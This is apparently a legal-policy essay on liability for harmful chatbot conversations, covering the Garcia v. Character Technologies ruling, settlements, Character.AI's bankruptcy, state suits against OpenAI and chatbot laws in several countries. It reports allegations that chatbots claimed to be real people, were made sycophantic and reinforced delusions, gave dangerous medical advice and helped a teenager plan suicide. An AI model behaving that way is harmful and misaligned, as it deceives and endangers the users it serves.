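American courts have to decide whether a harmful conversation with a chatbot is speech or the result of a defective product. A reader who is upset by a novel generally can't sue the publisher, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including much that is cruel or disturbing. But under a rule called strict liability, someone injured when a heater catches fire can often get compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the heater was defective and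 that the defect caused the injury.

A chatbot has features of both speech and a manufactured product. When a jealous persona tells a user that nobody else would put up with her, the message is made of words, but no human author wrote it, and the company's choices about memory and training helped produce it. Families' lawyers therefore argue that the design is at fault, while companies reply that the complaint is really about the words.

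Internet companies can also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It applies poorly to chatbots because the company's own model generates the replies, although personas written by users could complicate this.

### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company over her son's death. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead in her *Order* (2025), signed on 20 May.

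| Claim | Outcome | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Survived, within limits | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Breach of a Florida law on simulating sexual activity online for under-16s | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the messages counted |
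| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted they were real people, and the boy allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | His fees and personal data may have been worth more than what he got in return |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct involved no physical contact and was not directed at his mother |

The claim that failed is the closest to what most people would call psychological abuse. In Florida it requires outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact. Conway cited an earlier decision that sexually explicit remarks aren't enough. An adult in Florida harassed by a chatbot for months would therefore probably struggle to win on this ground, however distressed she was. The deception claim would also be hard to win for the many users who know their companion is artificial.

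On product liability, Conway started from a long line of cases in which courts refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, including cases over a violent video game and Dungeons & Dragons. But something that delivers ideas can be a product. In an earlier Florida case, a man hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because he objected to how it worked, not the ideas in it.

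Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia could pursue her complaints that the app didn't confirm users' ages, lacked reporting tools, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and made characters imitate human mannerisms, but she couldn't use product liability to attack "ideas or expressions within the app". Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed the boy, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

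This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which a lawyer can describe without quoting the chatbot's replies. It is harder to apply to mannerisms, since a character's "uhm" is both a design choice and a piece of dialogue. Sycophancy is harder still, because although the company chose the training method, a family would have to quote the chatbot's replies to show the defect. Role-play that ignores consent may be an easier case, because an app without a working stop signal is missing a feature regardless of what the scene contains. That is an inference from Conway's reasoning, and another judge could disagree.

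The defendants also argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, as a beer seller had done for her customers in an earlier case, but said it first had to show that the characters' output was speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway said the defendants hadn't explained how the two were alike, or why words strung together by a language model are speech.

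Conway drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI decide which posts to remove. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She didn't rule that it is unprotected, and more evidence could have changed her answer.

The court also kept Google in the case. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing power without which the app wouldn't exist, and that Google's researchers had warned of the dangers. If other courts accept this reasoning, a family could seek compensation from a large supplier when the company that ran the chatbot has no money.

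### Settlements and a bankruptcy

The case never reached trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. The companies also settled with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker, reports that courts dismissed Garcia's case and three other family lawsuits "with prejudice" in October 2026, so the families can't bring the same claims again. The settlement terms aren't on the public docket.

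As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen. Settlements can compensate families sooner than a trial would, but they leave later plaintiffs without a verdict to rely on. A settlement also doesn't show that the allegations were true, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself under a court's supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company has agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).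 Garcia's complaint states that the company had announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google two years earlier.

Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company. Governments can usually continue to enforce consumer law, but they have to wait with the other creditors for any money. If Character.AI went bankrupt, Kentucky could still win its case against the company but might collect very little.

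### Why states sue under consumer law

Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after the parties in Garcia announced their settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre says in an interview (Frances and Pierre, 2026) that the state accuses the company of unfair, false, misleading or deceptive acts.

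States that sue under consumer protection law avoid some of the problem of proving causation. A family suing over a death has to show that a chatbot contributed to it, whereas a state usually has to show only that a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them, for example by advertising an app as safe for teenagers when it knew that the filters often failed. The state could prove this with internal emails and test results, even if nobody can establish why a particular user became ill.

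Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. It also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, and its attorney general opened a criminal investigation into the company, according to Rinkerman (2026). On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

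OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers and that they spend on average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even with that average, a small number of teenagers could be using it for hours. The states have reason to think such lawsuits can work, since Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social media platforms.

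In early November 2026 a family sued Google in California, alleging that Gemini had helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide. The claims include defective design, negligence and a breach of California's companion chatbot law, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) appeared that month. The girl reached Gemini through Google's search page on a school laptop, so the case may test whether the companion chatbot law covers a general-purpose assistant.

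Private lawsuits against OpenAI are also multiplying. MLex reports that lawyers told a California judge to expect at least 50 over suicide and other self-harm. Free speech is at issue again in a federal case in Florida over a mass shooting that ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

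### What the statutes require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and referring users to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

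Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a company owes the extra duties only to users it knows are minors, so it has a reason not to find out users' ages. The law also has no rule on whether a violent scene between adults must stop when the user asks.

Most other laws leave role-play between an adult and a chatbot alone unless the material is illegal.

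| Law or proposal | Main duty | Who can enforce it | Effect on role-play with adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Disclosure, suicide protocol, extra protection for known minors | Injured users | No general limit on scenes |
| New York, companion law (2025) | Suicide protocol, reminders that the chatbot isn't human | State attorney general | No general limit on scenes |
| US Senate, GUARD Act as introduced in 2025 | Check ages and bar minors from AI companions | Federal and state attorneys general | Adults would have to prove their age |
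| UK, Online Safety Act | Reduce illegal content and protect children, on services within its scope | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Only illegal material |
| EU, AI Act | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm; disclosure of AI | National authorities, mainly | Possibly, if a chatbot manipulates the user |
| Italy, data protection law | A lawful basis for using personal data | Data protection authority | Only indirectly |
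| Australia, online safety codes | Keep minors away from sexual and self-harm content | eSafety Commissioner | Age checks for adults |
| China, draft rules of December 2025 | Respond to dependence and crises, remind users after two hours | Government regulators | Yes, including limits on content |

JCOTS counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 American states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Ten of those laws contain specific provisions for minors. One reason is that a White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety, so bills about children were easier to defend.

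Another 2025 bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defects under federal law. That would settle part of the argument in Garcia, though a statute can't override the First Amendment.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by treating software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a user could claim for diagnosed depression but not for brief distress. The user would still have to prove a defect and a causal link, although courts can presume either in some technically difficult cases. The directive excludes information from its definition of a product, so European courts may face much the same problem as Conway in separating a chatbot's design from its words.

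Italy acted against a companion chatbot before any of these laws existed, using data protection law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million. The authority objected that Replika had no proper legal basis for using the data and no effective age checks. It could act quickly because it didn't have to prove that Replika had made anyone ill. Italy has since required parental consent for children under 14 to use AI.

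Australia's codes took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026. China's draft rules would require a person to take over the conversation when a user expresses an intention to die by suicide. They would also require a guardian's consent before a minor uses a chatbot for emotional companionship. The draft calls for companies to assess users' emotional state and dependence, which would involve far more monitoring than California's law does. The final rules may differ.

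In Britain, the Online Safety Act applies more easily to a site like Character.AI, where users publish personas for others, than to an app in which each person talks to one built-in companion. McGlynn and colleagues, who cover the law up to 9 March 2026, want the Act to include all chatbots and to impose all its duties on them, not only the duties on the most serious illegal content. They also want Ofcom's voluntary guidance on violence against women and girls to become mandatory, and individuals to have a clear right to sue chatbot companies.

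### English criminal law and a chatbot without intent

Most serious crimes in England require a person who did something forbidden with a guilty state of mind. If a companion app sends a woman an unwanted image of genitals, there may therefore be nobody to prosecute. It is a crime for a person to send one intentionally in order to alarm or humiliate her, or for sexual gratification while reckless about her distress. But a language model isn't a legal person and has no intention that a court could recognise, and the company's staff probably don't know that the conversation took place.

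Chatbot-simulated abuse presents a different problem, because a human user takes part but the victim is fictional. McGlynn and colleagues think two existing offences could apply. A character card that sets up a rape scene might break the Obscene Publications Act. The scene itself might count as a grossly offensive message sent over a public network, which is an offence even if nobody receives it and the sender intends no harm. They expect few prosecutions, because the police have other priorities and little awareness of the problem.

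A stronger reason for caution about the network offence is that it would apply to the person typing, who could be a woman acting out her own fantasy with Viktor, the gang leader. The company that gave her no reliable way to stop him would be a more sensible target.

McGlynn and colleagues propose a new offence of dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot. A company or individual would commit it by deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. A chatbot could be dangerous because it generates content that risks causing or contributing to serious physical or psychological harm to users. As with dangerous driving or selling unsafe food, the prosecution wouldn't have to prove that the defendant intended to cause harm.

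The proposal would solve the problem of intent because courts would judge the company's precautions instead of the chatbot's state of mind. Prosecutors could also act before a user is seriously hurt. But nobody has as clear an idea of how a careful chatbot company behaves as the reasonably clear one courts have of a careful driver. Almost any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users carries some risk of contributing to serious harm, so guilt would depend mostly on what counts as a reasonable step. Researchers have barely tested safeguards for sexual and abusive role-play.

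A working stop signal would be a good legal requirement because it is cheap to provide and easy to check. Requiring companies to detect every suicidal user would not be reasonable, since no company can do it.

### Free expression and strict liability

Free-speech advocates fear that courts will make it too easy to restrict what chatbots can discuss. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from an American free-speech group, argues that if the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output, the government will have "almost limitless power" to regulate the information AI provides. It adds that people could use lawsuits to force developers to remove ideas they dislike. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from a conservative think tank, likewise argues that Conway got the question wrong.

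A government that could freely censor chatbots could stop them from criticising it or discussing abortion. Readers have an interest in receiving such information whether or not a human wrote it. It would be safer for courts to treat most chatbot output as protected speech and then ask whether a particular rule is justified.

Free-speech protection for chatbot output wouldn't make companies immune from liability. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. It rejected her free-speech defence because her words were part of how she caused his death. But prosecutors could prove Carter's state of mind, which they couldn't do with a chatbot. Rules about age checks, reporting tools and stop signals would be much easier to justify than a rule against cruel characters, because they mostly leave adults free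 to discuss any idea.

The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, argues that strict liability compensates visible harm but may discourage AI systems that do more good than harm overall. Courts rarely hear from people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide. Negligence may be the better standard for ambiguous conversations, because a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. The case for strict liability is stronger when a company omits a basic safety feature.

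A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope. It also considers whether lawsuits could instead overwhelm the AI industry. So far, the lawsuits have helped bankrupt one company but have not produced a judgment that establishes other companies' legal duties.

### Privacy, vague duties and thin evidence

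Laws that protect minors usually require companies to find out who is a minor, which means collecting information about adults too. A leaked record linking someone's passport to months of sexual role-play could do more harm than the role-play itself. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages, so age checks aren't automatically unconstitutional. But people also use general-purpose assistants for homework and medical questions, so checking everyone's age before they can ask anything affects far more speech. Legislators could limit the check to sexual features and let a separate service confirm that a user is an adult without passing on their name.

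Vague duties can also make companies block too much. A company that doesn't know when a story becomes "harmful" may refuse all stories about abuse, including survivors' own. Even SB 243's more concrete duties can be interpreted in different ways. If a company fails to show a minor 100 break reminders, it might owe $1,000 for one continuing violation or $100,000 for 100 separate ones. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples and tests that companies can run before release.

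JCOTS acknowledges that little research establishes a causal connection between particular design features and harm across the population. It still recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies haven't shown enough commitment to safety on their own. It also cites the history of social media, where voluntary promises mostly failed and a lack of public data delayed action.

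That argument is stronger for some duties than for others. Legislators can require a crisis protocol on fairly weak evidence because it places little burden on adults, but they should need much better evidence to ban adult role-play, which many people value. JCOTS recommends targeting design features instead of content and reviewing each law's effects after it passes.

Such a review needs data that companies now keep private. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures will show how often the systems detected a possible crisis, but not how many crises they missed or whether anyone got help.
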